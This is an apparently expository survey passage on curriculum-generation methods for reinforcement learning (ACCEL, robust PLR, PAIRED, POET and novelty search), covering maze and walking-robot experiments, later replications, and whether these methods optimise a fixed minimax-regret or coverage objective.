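Suppose a level begins as an empty room with a start and a goal. An untrained student wanders around and reaches the goal only occasionally, so the room gets a high score and enters the buffer. After a replay, ACCEL makes five random edits to a copy. If the new walls seal off the goal, the student can't gain anything there and the copy should get a low score. If the walls land in a far corner, the copy is about as hard as the original and may stay in the buffer, though the student only gets the same route with a slightly different view. If the walls force a detour that the student sometimes misses, the copy gets a high score.

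By this time the student is getting better at crossing the empty room, so the room's score falls below those of other levels. The next edits can then start from the copy with the detour, and may add a second detour or turn the first into a dead end. A barrier of twelve walls can therefore grow over several rounds instead of appearing all at once, provided that the versions along the way score highly enough to be kept.

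Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one such line of descent to its 63rd generation. They saved copies of the student after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 updates and tested all four on mazes from the line. Every copy could solve the maze from generation 27, although by ACCEL's score the earliest copy still had the most to learn from it. On the maze from generation 63, only the last two copies earned high returns. The mazes became harder as the student improved, at least along this line.

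A single ancestor can also have quite different descendants. For example, three edited versions of a maze looked similar from the starting position but required the student to go different ways. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that this variety may stop the student from memorising routes. But the buffer can also lose variety. In a small test environment with lava, descendants of ten original levels dominated the buffer more when it was smaller and received no newly generated levels, and the student did worse on test levels.

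### What editing added in the mazes

In the main maze comparison, domain randomisation and robust PLR drew between 0 and 60 walls at random, while ACCEL started from empty rooms. After 20,000 updates, the interquartile mean solve rate, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, was close to perfect for ACCEL and below 80% for PLR. The ordinary averages over the twelve test environments were 0.90 for ACCEL, 0.71 for PLR and 0.62 for domain randomisation. ACCEL clearly led on both measures, but its ordinary average shows that some of its runs still failed on some maps.

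The same students then faced mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, more than ten times the area of their training mazes. ACCEL's students solved 53% and PLR's 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful students approximately followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that works in any maze whose walls are all connected. On mazes of 101 by 101 tiles, ACCEL's success rate dropped to 8% and PLR's to 4%.

Starting from empty rooms mattered little here, since ACCEL averaged 0.88 when it began with random mazes instead. In a separate test, Parker-Holder and colleagues isolated the effect of the edits by comparing three versions that all started from random mazes and trained for 10,000 updates. The version with random edits averaged 0.79. Replacing the edited levels with an equal number of new random ones lowered the average to 0.58. The third version used an editor trained by reinforcement learning to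 raise a level's score, and it averaged 0.74. With five runs each, the gap between random and learned editing is within the noise, but the benefit of editing over more random levels is fairly clear.

PAIRED left open whether a curriculum needs a network that learns what makes a maze difficult. In the maze experiments, ACCEL edits levels at random and keeps them by a fixed rule, so no part of the teacher learns about design. The results show that selection alone can produce increasingly complex levels, as long as small changes can accumulate. A learned editor might still be useful elsewhere, and ACCEL used one in the lava environment after a comparison with random edits.

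### Walking robots and the comparison with POET

The other main test used a simulated two-legged robot that must walk over stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. Eight numbers describe a terrain by setting the ranges for these obstacles. Many settings are too hard for a beginner, and the researchers suspect that students trained on them learn to avoid the penalty for falling and never try to walk forward.

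After 30,000 updates, the average return over six test terrains was 203 for ACCEL, 103 for PLR and 61 for domain randomisation. Starting with easy terrains mattered much more than starting simple had in the mazes. When ACCEL began with terrains from the full range instead, its average was 141, so a large part of its lead over PLR came from the easy start.

POET used the same robot in 2019, with many students and terrains evolving together. To compare ACCEL with POET directly, Parker-Holder and colleagues switched to POET's simpler, five-number description of terrain and adopted its difficulty thresholds. Under these thresholds, a terrain is extremely challenging if it has high stumps, wide pits and very rough ground all at once. The share of ACCEL's buffer that met this standard grew during training, although ACCEL does not reward novelty or extreme settings.

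ACCEL needed far less computation than POET to reach this level of complexity. The paper's introduction puts its simulator use at less than 0.05% of POET's, but the results section puts it at 2.07 billion steps, or less than 0.5% of POET's.

Although ACCEL's buffer contained difficult terrains, its students succeeded only 12% of the time on new terrains from the extremely challenging class, compared with 1% for PLR. The researchers also recreated six terrain settings that POET's agents had solved, on which ACCEL's average success rate ranged from 0 to 12%. This comparison puts ACCEL at a disadvantage, because each POET agent had to solve one fixed terrain, while ACCEL's single student faced a newly generated terrain on every attempt. The results support the claim that ACCEL can generate terrains as complex as POET's with much less compute, but they don't show that its student could cross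 them as POET's specialised agents did.

### Later tests of the early results

Some of the advantage that PLR and ACCEL showed over domain randomisation in mazes may have come from weak implementations of that baseline. Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) reimplemented the methods in *JaxUED* and ran each one ten times. With up to 60 walls, average solve rates were 0.69 for domain randomisation, 0.72 for both PLR and ACCEL, and 0.66 for robust PLR. Domain randomisation had scored only 0.62 and 0.55 in two earlier codebases. With up to 25 walls, it scored 0.54 in *JaxUED*, more than the two versions of PLR (0.47 and 0.46).

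One difference is how the program handles unfinished episodes. The usual code for PLR runs every level for a fixed number of steps and then moves on, cutting off any episode still in progress. Coward and colleagues let domain randomisation finish each episode before drawing a new level, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. They don't measure how much this change contributed on its own, but their results make the early evidence for selection in small mazes look much weaker. The evidence that selection makes training levels more complex does not depend on this comparison.

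Researchers have nevertheless kept the replay rule and changed other parts. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses PLR's mix of score and age to choose among its stored levels. *PACE* (2026) keeps the buffer but scores a level by how much the student's parameters change.

*Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to language models that learn to solve reasoning problems. Here, a level is a group of settings for a program that writes puzzles, such as how many numbers an arithmetic puzzle contains and how large they are. The method stores settings that produce puzzles the model can solve but not reliably, gives extra priority to those it hasn't used lately, and mutates some of them to find new ones. On a task called DICE, it scored 71.8, while the comparison methods levelled off at 33.3.

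The stated objective of Faro and colleagues is the model's average performance over all settings, which corresponds to Laplace's rule, not minimax regret. They use regret only to decide what the model should practise next. A designer can therefore select tasks by regret to advance a different objective, so a teacher's preference for high-regret levels does not by itself show which objective the designer had.

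The broadest recent comparison is *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026), which tested 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs of each combination. It included a control that trained without selection, using only random terrains scaled down to a tenth of full difficulty. The table shows success rates for one of the robots, the Go1, on mild random terrain (a quarter of full difficulty) and on terrain types that no method had trained on.

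| Method | Mild random terrain | Unfamiliar terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | **45.1%** |
| Domain randomisation, easy levels only | **61.6%** | 38.6% |

On mild terrain, practising on easy levels beat both selection methods. ACCEL did better than this on the unfamiliar terrain, so its edits apparently added something that easy practice did not. Across the 20 combinations of five robots and four sets of test terrain, ACCEL was among the best methods in 11 and domain randomisation at full difficulty in none. A method counted as among the best if it was not significantly worse than the leader.

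The method most often in the leading group, with 13 of 20, was adapted from a curriculum that robotics engineers already use. It makes a terrain harder when at least half of the robots on it succeed, and easier when the robots cover less than half the distance they were told to travel. It does not estimate regret or keep a ranked buffer.

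## How does POET create tasks without measuring regret?

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, is the oldest of the four methods and does not use a score to approximate regret. It trains many students at once, each on its own terrain. It adds a new terrain only if a student's return there passes a filter, and it favours terrains unlike those it has already used. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) hoped that this process could keep producing harder and more varied problems for as long as the space of terrains and the available computing allowed.

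### The walker and its terrains

Each student is a neural network that controls the same simulated two-legged robot as in ACCEL's walking tests. The robot must cross a two-dimensional obstacle course from left to right. It earns reward for moving forward and loses a little for tilting its body and using its motors. Falling subtracts 100 points and ends the episode. Wang and colleagues call a terrain solved when the student reaches the far end with a return of at least 230.

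As in those tests, a few numbers set the size of the obstacles and the roughness of the ground, and a random seed fixes the details. A mutation raises or lowers some or all of these numbers by a small amount, such as 0.2 for stump height or 0.4 for gap width. Each number has a maximum, which limits the levels POET can create.

### From flat ground to a population

A run starts with flat ground and one student with random weights. In every iteration, each student takes one training step on its own terrain using evolution strategies. This method tries 512 slightly different versions of the student's weights and moves the weights towards the versions that earned higher returns.

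At longer intervals, POET tries to add terrains:

1. A terrain can have offspring only if its student earns at least 200 there.
2. POET picks eligible parents at random and mutates them until it has 512 children. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's student.
3. POET runs that copy on the child and discards the child if the return is below 50 or above 300. This filter is the minimal criterion.
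4. It ranks the remaining children by novelty.
5. Starting from the most novel child, it tries out all the current students there and gives the child the best of them. The child joins the population if its return is still between 50 and 300.
6. POET stops when it has admitted a set number of children. If the population is now too large, it retires the oldest terrains and their students.

POET removes the oldest terrains first, whether or not a student has solved them. It keeps their descriptions in an archive so that it can check whether a new terrain resembles an old one.

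POET also tests transfers at regular intervals. It runs every student on every other terrain, both unchanged and after one training step there. If the best of these candidates does better than the terrain's current student, a copy of it replaces that student.

POET's filter loosens the rule of an earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, which keeps a maze only if some current solver can solve it. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule discards problems that solvers could learn to solve with a little training. POET keeps a terrain that no student can cross yet, provided that some student gets part of the way.

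This filter and regret don't always select the same terrains. Suppose that crossing a whole course scores about 330, and that a third of the way along there is a gap too wide for any policy to jump. A student that walks to the edge and stops scores about 110, so the terrain passes the filter. Its regret is zero because no policy could do better, so a teacher that measured regret exactly would not choose it. In POET, the terrain takes up a place until it is old enough to retire, but its student never reaches 200, so POET creates no new terrains from it.

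### How novelty depends on what came before

In the 2019 version, the novelty of a terrain E is its average distance from the five most similar terrains that POET has admitted so far:

$$N(E) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \lVert e(E) - e(E_j)\rVert,$$

where e(E) is the list of numbers that describes the terrain, and E₁ to E₅ are its nearest neighbours in the population and the archive.

For a simpler example, suppose that terrains differ only in the height of their tallest stump, and that POET averages over two neighbours instead of five. It has admitted terrains with heights of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. A child with a height of 0.6 is 0.2 and 0.4 away from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.3. Once POET has admitted this child, a second child with a height of 0.6 has a novelty of only 0.1, while one with a height of 0.8 has a novelty of 0.3.

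The second child has a lower novelty score than the first, even though no student has changed. POET's novelty score depends on the history of the run as well as the students' policies, so it can't be a fixed meta-objective.

### The first experiments

Wang and colleagues first tested whether evolution strategies, the optimiser POET uses, could learn POET's terrains directly. They took five terrains that POET had created and solved, with wide gaps, rugged ground, high stumps, tall steps, or a mixture of gaps and stumps. They trained five new students on each terrain, starting from random weights. The best score on any terrain was 39.6, far below the 230 that counts as a solution. The students typically learned to walk up to an obstacle and stand still, because that avoids the penalty for falling.

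A second control used a hand-made curriculum that started on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings in small steps towards one of POET's terrains, moving on each time the student scored 200. The target terrains were classed as challenging, very challenging or extremely challenging if they passed one, two or all three of the thresholds that the ACCEL comparison later adopted. Given as much computation as POET had used on the target and its direct ancestors, the curriculum could often solve the challenging terrains but fell well short on the other two classes.

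Transfers seem to account for much of POET's success. When Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without them, it solved no extremely challenging terrain. In one run with transfers, a student on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, a copy of it moved to a new terrain with small stumps, where it kept stumbling but learned over several hundred iterations to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, this student replaced the shuffling one on the flat ground, and further training raised its return there to 349. The original student reached only 309 with the same amount of training and no transfer.

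Both controls had to reach targets that POET had already solved, so the choice of targets guaranteed POET's success. The results show that POET reaches some terrains these controls don't, but not that it would solve a terrain chosen by someone else. Wang and colleagues accept that POET can't guarantee reaching a target set in advance. The experiment without transfers is better evidence because both versions of POET generated their own terrains.

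### What Enhanced POET changed

The 2019 novelty measure works only for terrains that a fixed list of numbers can describe. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with one that compares terrains by how students perform on them. POET runs all current and archived students on a terrain and clips very low and very high returns to ignore differences among students that all fail or all cross easily. It then ranks the students, scales the ranks from −0.5 to 0.5, and treats the resulting list as the terrain's position. A terrain's novelty is still its average distance to its five nearest neighbours.

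Suppose students A, B and C rank in that order on flat ground, which gives the terrain the position (0.5, 0, −0.5). On slightly rougher ground they all score 40 points less but rank the same, so the distance between the two terrains is zero and the rougher one isn't novel by this measure. On a terrain with stumps, C comes first and A last, perhaps because C walks with one leg raised. That terrain's position is (−0.5, 0, 0.5), at a distance of 1.41 from flat ground. A terrain can therefore be much harder without being novel if the students' ranking stays the same.

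The measure doesn't refer to stumps or gaps, so Wang and colleagues could use a far more flexible description of terrain. A small neural network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The first networks are very simple and produce flat or sloping ground. Mutations then add nodes and connections, which make the landscapes more intricate. In principle, such networks can produce a landscape of any shape.

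The third change made transfers harder. A visiting student now has to beat the highest of the resident's last five scores, both before and after one training step. In the original version, about half of attempts to replace a resident succeeded, many probably because of a lucky run. The new test cut the success rate to 22%, and POET reached terrains of the same difficulty and variety with about 80% of the computation.

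### Counting novel terrains

Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to tell whether a run was still producing anything new, called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A terrain counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when POET creates it, judged against every student the run has produced so far, including retired ones, and if POET eventually solves it. The second condition excludes terrains like the one with the uncrossable gap.

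The published curves show the median of five runs for each version. The count rose at about the same rate in both at first, but levelled off in the original POET after around 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, its growth slowed somewhat after 30,000 iterations, but it was still rising at 60,000, when the runs ended. Each of these runs kept 40 terrains active and took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

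This comparison changed both the algorithm and the description of terrain. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its limited set of obstacles, and another of their results supports this. With the new novelty measure and the old obstacles, POET reached the same variety and difficulty as before but needed 82% more computation. The new measure helped only when the terrains were richer too. They expect Enhanced POET to level off as well, once it runs out of new obstacle courses that the robot could physically cross.

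They then repeated the control experiments on the new terrains. From each of five runs they took an early, a middle and a late terrain, choosing at each stage the one where the first student's starting return was lowest. They tried to solve each of the 15 targets directly, with evolution strategies and with PPO, the algorithm that PAIRED uses. They also tried both algorithms with a curriculum that began with flat ground and raised the target's hills and dips to full height in steps of 2%. They made five attempts with each combination, 300 in total.

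The controls could solve early targets but did significantly worse than POET on middle and late ones, and direct training solved none of the late ones. This makes it less likely that the 2019 result came from a weak optimiser or an unlucky curriculum. The targets were again terrains that POET had solved, however. The controls' budget covered POET's work on the target's direct line of ancestors and on transfers into it. It apparently left out the training of students elsewhere in the population, some of which later supplied those transfers. (ACCEL later built terrains of similar difficulty far more cheaply.)

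### Is POET a population of minimax teachers?

Dennis and colleagues used a population of minimax teachers to stand in for POET. In *WATTS*, Dharna, Summers and colleagues (2022) rebuilt both methods from a common set of parts, and they object that the PAIRED paper "incorrectly casts POET as a minimax algorithm".

The steps of the algorithm mostly support this objection. Suppose three child environments give returns of −90, 60 and 290. A minimax teacher would choose the first, where the student falls almost at once. POET discards that one and ranks the other two by novelty, so the easier one may well come first.

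One passage in the 2019 paper gives the minimax description some support: if too many children pass the filter, POET admits those with the lowest returns first. But the paper's pseudocode and general description rank them by novelty instead, as does the 2020 paper. If the 2019 experiments followed that one passage, POET did favour low returns, though never below 50. Even then, it would have applied this preference only when a terrain joined the population. A minimax teacher keeps adjusting tasks to lower the student's return, whereas a terrain in POET never changes once admitted, and everything that happens there afterwards tends to raise the return.

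Wald's rule also requires a single policy, which it judges by its worst return, and POET doesn't search for one. Wang and colleagues tested the students from one run on all of its first 80 terrains. Students often failed on terrains created after their own, as expected, but they also had only limited success on earlier ones. None could solve most of the 80. A specialist that fails on most other terrains is a very poor choice under Wald's rule, and POET doesn't train it to improve on terrains it isn't paired with.

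Dharna and colleagues' comparison of POET with PAIRED is more useful than the minimax label. They describe POET's filter as a yes-or-no test, which gives very little information about where to look next. A child terrain passes whether the student's return is 51 or 299, and fails whether it is 49 or −90. PAIRED replaces this test with a quantity that its teacher can try to increase, but POET has no such quantity for difficulty. POET's terrains get harder because easy children fail the filter once students have improved, and because the most novel of the remaining children often have larger obstacles than any before them.

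### Local objectives and a missing total

Some parts of POET do optimise. Training raises each student's return on its own terrain, and a student transferred from another terrain replaces the current one only if it scores higher there. Both processes increase the same function, which stays fixed while the terrain is active. POET may therefore have 20 or 40 fixed objectives at a given moment, one for each active terrain.

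POET does not maximise the total return of its population. Suppose the population is full, the student on the oldest terrain earns 320, and POET replaces that terrain with a new one where the best student earns 60. The total falls by 260. POET makes this kind of replacement every time a new terrain passes the filter and the population is full. An optimiser can also accept a short-term loss to escape a dead end, but POET's rule for adding and removing terrains doesn't depend on the total at all.

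By the resting-point test, POET would stop only when students no longer improved, transfers no longer succeeded, and no child of an eligible terrain could pass the filter. A run can reach this state when its students have learned almost nothing. When Dharna and colleagues reproduced the walker experiment, one kind of student quickly learned to score above the filter's upper limit on flat ground but could barely reach the lower limit on anything harder, so POET stopped adding difficult terrains. Training students whose actions included some randomness restored the usual progress.

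A run can therefore settle with a single fast walker on nearly flat ground or, much later, with a large set of difficult terrains. It is hard to think of a function, chosen in advance because it relates to skill or variety, that would make both outcomes optimal.

### Is ANNECS an objective?

ANNECS is a cumulative count, so it can't fall, and any process that occasionally solves a new terrain will raise it. It looks like a better candidate for an objective because it rises throughout a successful run, but that rise doesn't show whether the process maximises the count or only adds to it as a side effect.

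There is some evidence that POET isn't maximising this count. Enhanced POET's count rose more slowly after 30,000 iterations because the terrains had become harder and students needed longer to reach the score at which a terrain can have offspring. A process designed for a high count would choose terrains that only just met the conditions and that a student could solve within a few iterations. POET picks the most novel children that pass its filter, even if they will take thousands of iterations to solve.

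ANNECS also depends on the order in which a run meets its terrains. Two runs could end with the same students but different counts if the order in one made more terrains look new. For these reasons it is best understood as a measurement of a run, as Wang and colleagues introduced it. It could become an objective if someone used it to choose between versions of POET, or rewarded a teacher for raising it. The designer would then have reason to worry about long series of nearly identical terrains.

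### Searching for novelty

The idea of rewarding novelty comes from an earlier dispute about evolutionary algorithms, which normally keep the candidates that score best on an objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that an ambitious objective often misleads the search because it gives no credit for the intermediate discoveries, or stepping stones, that a solution requires. Their example is a woven finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart seems like progress but tightens the trap, while pushing them together loosens it.

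Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. It describes each candidate's behaviour by a few numbers, such as where a robot ends up in a maze, and rewards candidates whose behaviour is far from that of earlier ones. They tested it in mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal tended to get stuck in these dead ends. Novelty search needed significantly fewer trials to find controllers that reached the goal. In a separate task with a two-legged robot, novelty search also produced controllers that walked significantly further than those from a search that rewarded walking.

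Lehman and Stanley describe this as search without an objective, but they also write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". The two statements are compatible if "objective" means a final goal someone set for the search, but not if it means any quantity that selection favours.

POET's results give the stepping-stone argument some support, because nobody could easily have guessed that practising on stumps first would help a student walk better on flat ground. But POET has an ordinary objective inside each pair and has none only when it chooses terrains. That benefit came directly from a transfer, which POET accepts only if it raises a return. Neither POET paper reports a run without the novelty ranking, so we don't know how much novelty contributed. Choosing at random among the children that passed the filter might have worked nearly as well.

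### Does novelty search lead anywhere in particular?

If selection always favours rare candidates, they should eventually spread out. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty Search*, argue that novelty search does this. A candidate's novelty changes from generation to generation, so the search has no fixed landscape of peaks and valleys to climb. However, they conclude that in the long run it behaves like drawing behaviours uniformly at random. This is useful because a designer can't draw behaviours directly, only things like the weights of a robot's network, and most random weights may produce much the same behaviour. *BR-NS* (2021) likewise describes the archive of a novelty search as converging to a uniform sample of the behaviour space.

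On this account, the process heads toward a particular end even though each step responds only to what came before. Wiegand (2020) goes further in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, saying that novelty search has an objective, which we can see by looking at the whole archive instead of single candidates. In a good archive, every point of the space is close to a stored point, and the stored points are well apart from each other. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, call these two aims meta-objectives and note that they conflict.

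Their clearest example uses strings of 16 binary digits. A search mutates strings it has already stored and keeps a new one only if it differs enough from all the others. The archive grows to 478 strings, and the last few are very hard to find. In a finite space, a search with a fixed novelty threshold must eventually run out of new items to keep.

Wiegand's evidence comes from an unbounded five-dimensional space, where the archive stopped covering more ground within 500 generations. This is weaker support because the definition of packing depends on the smallest distance between stored points, but Wiegand reports estimating packing from the largest. The search also took small steps of a fixed size, so it may just have become slow. Still, the argument that an archive can have an objective when its members don't is sound, and it doesn't depend on this experiment.

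Novelty search can keep moving after it has filled the space. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, ran it for 1,000 generations on a toy problem, a maze and a simulated robot arm. Long after the search had reached the limits of each space, it still favoured candidates whose offspring spread widely and evenly. They suggest that coverage is never perfectly even, so there is always a slightly emptier region to move into. Individuals would therefore keep changing while the archive as a whole hardly changed.

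### What coverage would mean for POET

The uniform-coverage argument fits the 2019 POET fairly well. Its terrains lie in a bounded space, and the distances between them don't depend on the students. Novelty alone would push the archive to spread evenly through that space. The filter limits the archive to terrains that some student can partly cross, and this region grows as students improve. A plausible implicit objective is therefore the share of the terrain space that POET's past and present students can solve together. This share is a fixed function of that set of students, and a designer could write the function down before training.

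There is some evidence that POET advances this aim. Wang and colleagues drew 3,000 terrains at random from the three difficulty classes and measured how far each was from the nearest terrain that POET had created and solved. These distances were significantly smaller with transfers than without. All three ordinary runs also produced and solved terrains in every difficulty class, though the terrains themselves differed. This kind of agreement between runs is evidence of convergence under the convergence test, but there were only three runs, and nobody deleted half a population to see whether POET would recover.

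POET still only loosely fits the description of a process that maximises coverage. Such a process would retire terrains that its other students could already cross, whereas POET retires the oldest. When POET retires a specialist along with its terrain, the remaining students may be unable to cross courses of that kind. Coverage by the active students can therefore shrink while coverage by all students, including retired ones, grows.

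Enhanced POET is a harder case, because its students define the space that novelty search is supposed to cover. In the earlier example, the distance between flat ground and slightly rough ground was zero, since students A, B and C finished in the same order on both. Suppose POET then produces a student D that comes first on flat ground and last on rough ground, while the others keep their order. The distance between the two terrains becomes 1.15, although neither terrain has changed. Every new student adds a coordinate and can move all the terrains relative to each other. The result of Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx concerns a fixed behaviour space, so we can't use it to determine what an even spread of terrains would be here, or whether POET approaches one.

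The richer terrains of the enhanced POET also make coverage harder to define. The share of possible landscapes that a population covers has no definite size until someone decides how much each kind of landscape counts. One designer might weight landscapes by roughness and another by the size of the network that draws them, and the same population could cover much of the space on one weighting and almost none on the other. Coverage is a possible fixed objective for the original POET, but it could be one for the enhanced version only if someone chose a weighting, which the algorithm doesn't do.

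### Can open-ended search be separated from optimisation?

Hertzmann (2022), in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, doubts that search without an objective is a separate kind of algorithm. Stanley and Lehman argued that open-ended search differs from optimisation because its objective keeps changing. Hertzmann replies that this difference tends to disappear when the search is written as a program. Applied to path planning, novelty search is essentially a variant of the rapidly exploring random tree, a standard method for finding a route to a goal. Methods that reward curiosity also use ordinary optimisers.

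POET's code uses familiar optimisation steps. It climbs towards higher returns, picks the best of several students and sorts a list by novelty. But a process made of such steps need not optimise anything as a whole. In the three-level game, a teacher and a student took turns making their best replies, and each move maximised something, yet the two kept cycling through the same moves. Hertzmann's argument shows that containing optimisers doesn't distinguish POET from other methods, but it leaves open whether POET as a whole has a single objective.

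Hertzmann also argues that people whose discoveries seem aimless usually have a vague aim. Stanley and Lehman cite Elvis Presley's sound, which came from playing around in the studio, as an example of discovery without an objective. Hertzmann answers that the band was trying to record a good song. A similarly vague aim for POET might be to find varied terrains and students that can cross them.

POET's designers probably had a goal like this in mind, but a great many outcomes would satisfy it. Flint's test of optimisation works only if the set of target states is small. "Varied terrains with capable students" is too loose a goal to test this way, because almost any collection of solved obstacle courses would meet it. For the original POET, broad coverage of a bounded terrain space could be made precise enough.

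## What fixed objective does the theory assign to regret-based methods?

For PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL, the theory has one candidate, the student's largest regret over all levels:

$$F(\pi)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \text{Regret}(\pi,\theta).$$

In the earlier example with three policies and three levels, F is 9 for policy A, 7 for B and 4 for C. Once the designer fixes the level space, the reward and the set of policies available to the student, F depends only on the policy, so it is a fixed meta-objective.

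No part of these programs computes F. The student only tries to raise its return on the level it is playing. The best possible return on that level is a constant, so every gain in return lowers regret by the same amount. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, write out the objective that they think PAIRED leaves unstated. In it, the teacher chooses a distribution over levels, and the student minimises the largest expected regret that any distribution could produce. That largest expected regret is F, because an average of regrets can't exceed the largest of them.

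### Why F is smallest at equilibrium

Dennis and colleagues proved that PAIRED's student minimises F at a Nash equilibrium, assuming that the teacher and the antagonist jointly make the best possible reply to the student. This means that no other combination of level and antagonist policy would widen the gap between the antagonist's return and the student's. Their proof uses the minimax theorem, but a shorter argument is enough. Let v be the gap at equilibrium.

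1. The teacher and the antagonist could have chosen any level and any policy for it. Since they can't do better than v, the student's largest regret over all levels is v, and F(π) = v.
2. Suppose the student switches to another policy, π′, while the other two stay as they are. The gap can't fall below v, or the student would have gained by switching.
3. F(π′) is the widest gap that any pairing could produce against π′. It is at least as wide as the gap from the current pairing, which is at least v. So F(π′) ≥ F(π).

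Therefore, no policy has a smaller F than the student's, although others may equal it. The argument doesn't depend on how the players reached the equilibrium or how the teacher builds its levels, so we can't use it to describe the curriculum during training or to determine whether training ever reaches an equilibrium.

### When the teacher and the antagonist act separately

Dennis and colleagues also proved a weaker result that doesn't need the joint reply. At any Nash equilibrium of PAIRED, the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The student could copy the antagonist and reduce the gap to zero, so at equilibrium the gap is zero or less. If some other level had a positive gap, the teacher would switch to it.

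It follows that F is no larger for the student than for the antagonist. The strength of this guarantee depends on the antagonist. If the antagonist comes within 0.05 of the best return on every level, so does the student. But in the earlier case, neither agent can use a key and the teacher sets no mazes that need one. Suppose both agents play the other mazes perfectly, and the best return on some locked maze is 0.8. The student's F is then at least 0.8, although the teacher measures zero regret on every maze.

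Some experimental evidence suggests that coordination matters. Dennis and colleagues tried two variants without a fixed antagonist. One, flexible PAIRED, treated whichever of two agents was doing better as the antagonist, and the other used a population of agents and several teachers. Both produced less complex mazes than ordinary PAIRED, and their students did worse on new maps, though still better than students trained with domain randomisation or the minimax teacher. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the loss of coordination is responsible, but the variants also changed the regret estimate. The population formula subtracts the average return of all the agents from the best agent's return, which with two agents halves the gap between them. A weaker reward for the teacher could explain part of the difference.

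### Why an equilibrium may require randomness

The proof applies only at an equilibrium, which may not exist. In the three-policy example, the game has an equilibrium only if both players can randomise, and mixing B and C then lowers the smallest possible F from 4 to 2.55. So the policy that minimises F depends on whether the designer allows mixtures.

Mixing helps because any weighted combination of two strategies is also a strategy, and expected regret changes in proportion to the weights. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) uses this kind of structure in a game between Nature and a decision-maker who learns from samples. It obtains an equilibrium from Sion's minimax theorem, which requires sets of strategies that are convex (closed under mixing) and compact (roughly, bounded and including their own limits).

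In PAIRED, the teacher and the antagonist may also have to coordinate their random choices. In the example, the best policy is B on levels 1 and 2 and C on level 3. The antagonist has to match its policy to the level the teacher chooses, so it has to know which level it is in. The proof by Dennis and colleagues allows this because it treats the teacher and the antagonist as one player that chooses a level and a policy together. But the antagonist in the maze experiments has the same narrow view as the student.

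If the antagonist can't tell which level the teacher has drawn, it satisfies the assumption only if its policy is the best possible on every level the teacher uses. The student could copy that policy and have no regret on any of those levels. At equilibrium the student is already doing at least this well, and those are the levels where its regret is highest, so F must be zero. With such an antagonist, the theorem therefore covers only cases in which one policy is best on every level. PAIRED's use of the antagonist's best run may soften this restriction, because an antagonist that varies its behaviour has several chances to happen on the right policy for the level, even if it doesn't know which level it is in.

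*SPADE* (2026), in which a teacher designs environments for a reasoning agent, explicitly assumes that one policy is optimal in every environment. Under that assumption, every pure-strategy equilibrium has zero regret in every environment. The assumption would seldom hold for PAIRED's mazes, because a student that has to look for the goal usually can't match a policy that already knows the way.

Monette and colleagues object to the proof on other grounds. Dennis and colleagues analysed a game with a finite list of deterministic policies, whereas PAIRED trains neural networks that choose actions at random. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't give a network that plays an average of their strategies, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply to the weights. This objection doesn't affect the three-step argument, which doesn't use that theorem, but it removes the assurance that an equilibrium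 exists.

Gradient training can also stop before the student has minimised F. It can settle at what Monette and colleagues call a first-order Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain appreciably from a small change to its weights, although a large change might help.

### A curriculum that moves while F stays fixed

A simple model shows how a changing curriculum can serve a fixed objective. Suppose there are three levels, and the student has a separate skill for each, s₁, s₂ and s₃, which practice raises from 0 to 1. Its regrets are

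$$1.0\,(1-s_1),\qquad 0.9\,(1-s_2),\qquad 0.8\,(1-s_3).$$

Each of the three skills improves only with practice on its own level, all three improve at the same rate, and the student forgets nothing. The teacher always sets a level with the highest regret.

| F | Skills s₁, s₂, s₃ | Levels with the highest regret | How practice divides from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | All on level 1 |
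| 0.9 | 0.10, 0, 0 | 1 and 2 | 47% and 53% |
| 0.8 | 0.20, 0.11, 0 | 1, 2 and 3 | 30%, 33% and 37% |
| 0.4 | 0.60, 0.56, 0.50 | 1, 2 and 3 | 30%, 33% and 37% |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | All, with no regret left | Any division |

Training starts with level 1 alone, adds level 2 when F falls to 0.9, and adds level 3 when F falls to 0.8. Someone who knew F could predict when each level would appear and how much practice it would get, though an observer who saw only new levels appearing as the student improved might call the process open-ended. PAIRED's move from 10-step to 20-step mazes works the same way.

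Level 3 gets the largest share of practice once the student starts practising it, even though its regret was lowest at the start. A given gain in skill removes less regret on level 3, so the student needs more practice there for regret to fall as fast as it does on the other levels.

The model works because of a fact about maxima, Danskin's theorem. Let x stand for the weights of the student's network. If a single level θ* has the highest regret, and returns change smoothly with the weights, then

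$$\nabla F(x)=\nabla_x\,\text{Regret}(\pi_x,\theta^*)=-\nabla_x\,U(\pi_x,\theta^*).$$

If the list of levels is finite and level 1 has strictly the highest regret, it will still have the highest regret after a small enough change to the weights, so F changes exactly as the regret on level 1 does. A student that follows the gradient of its return on level 1 therefore also moves in the direction that reduces F fastest.

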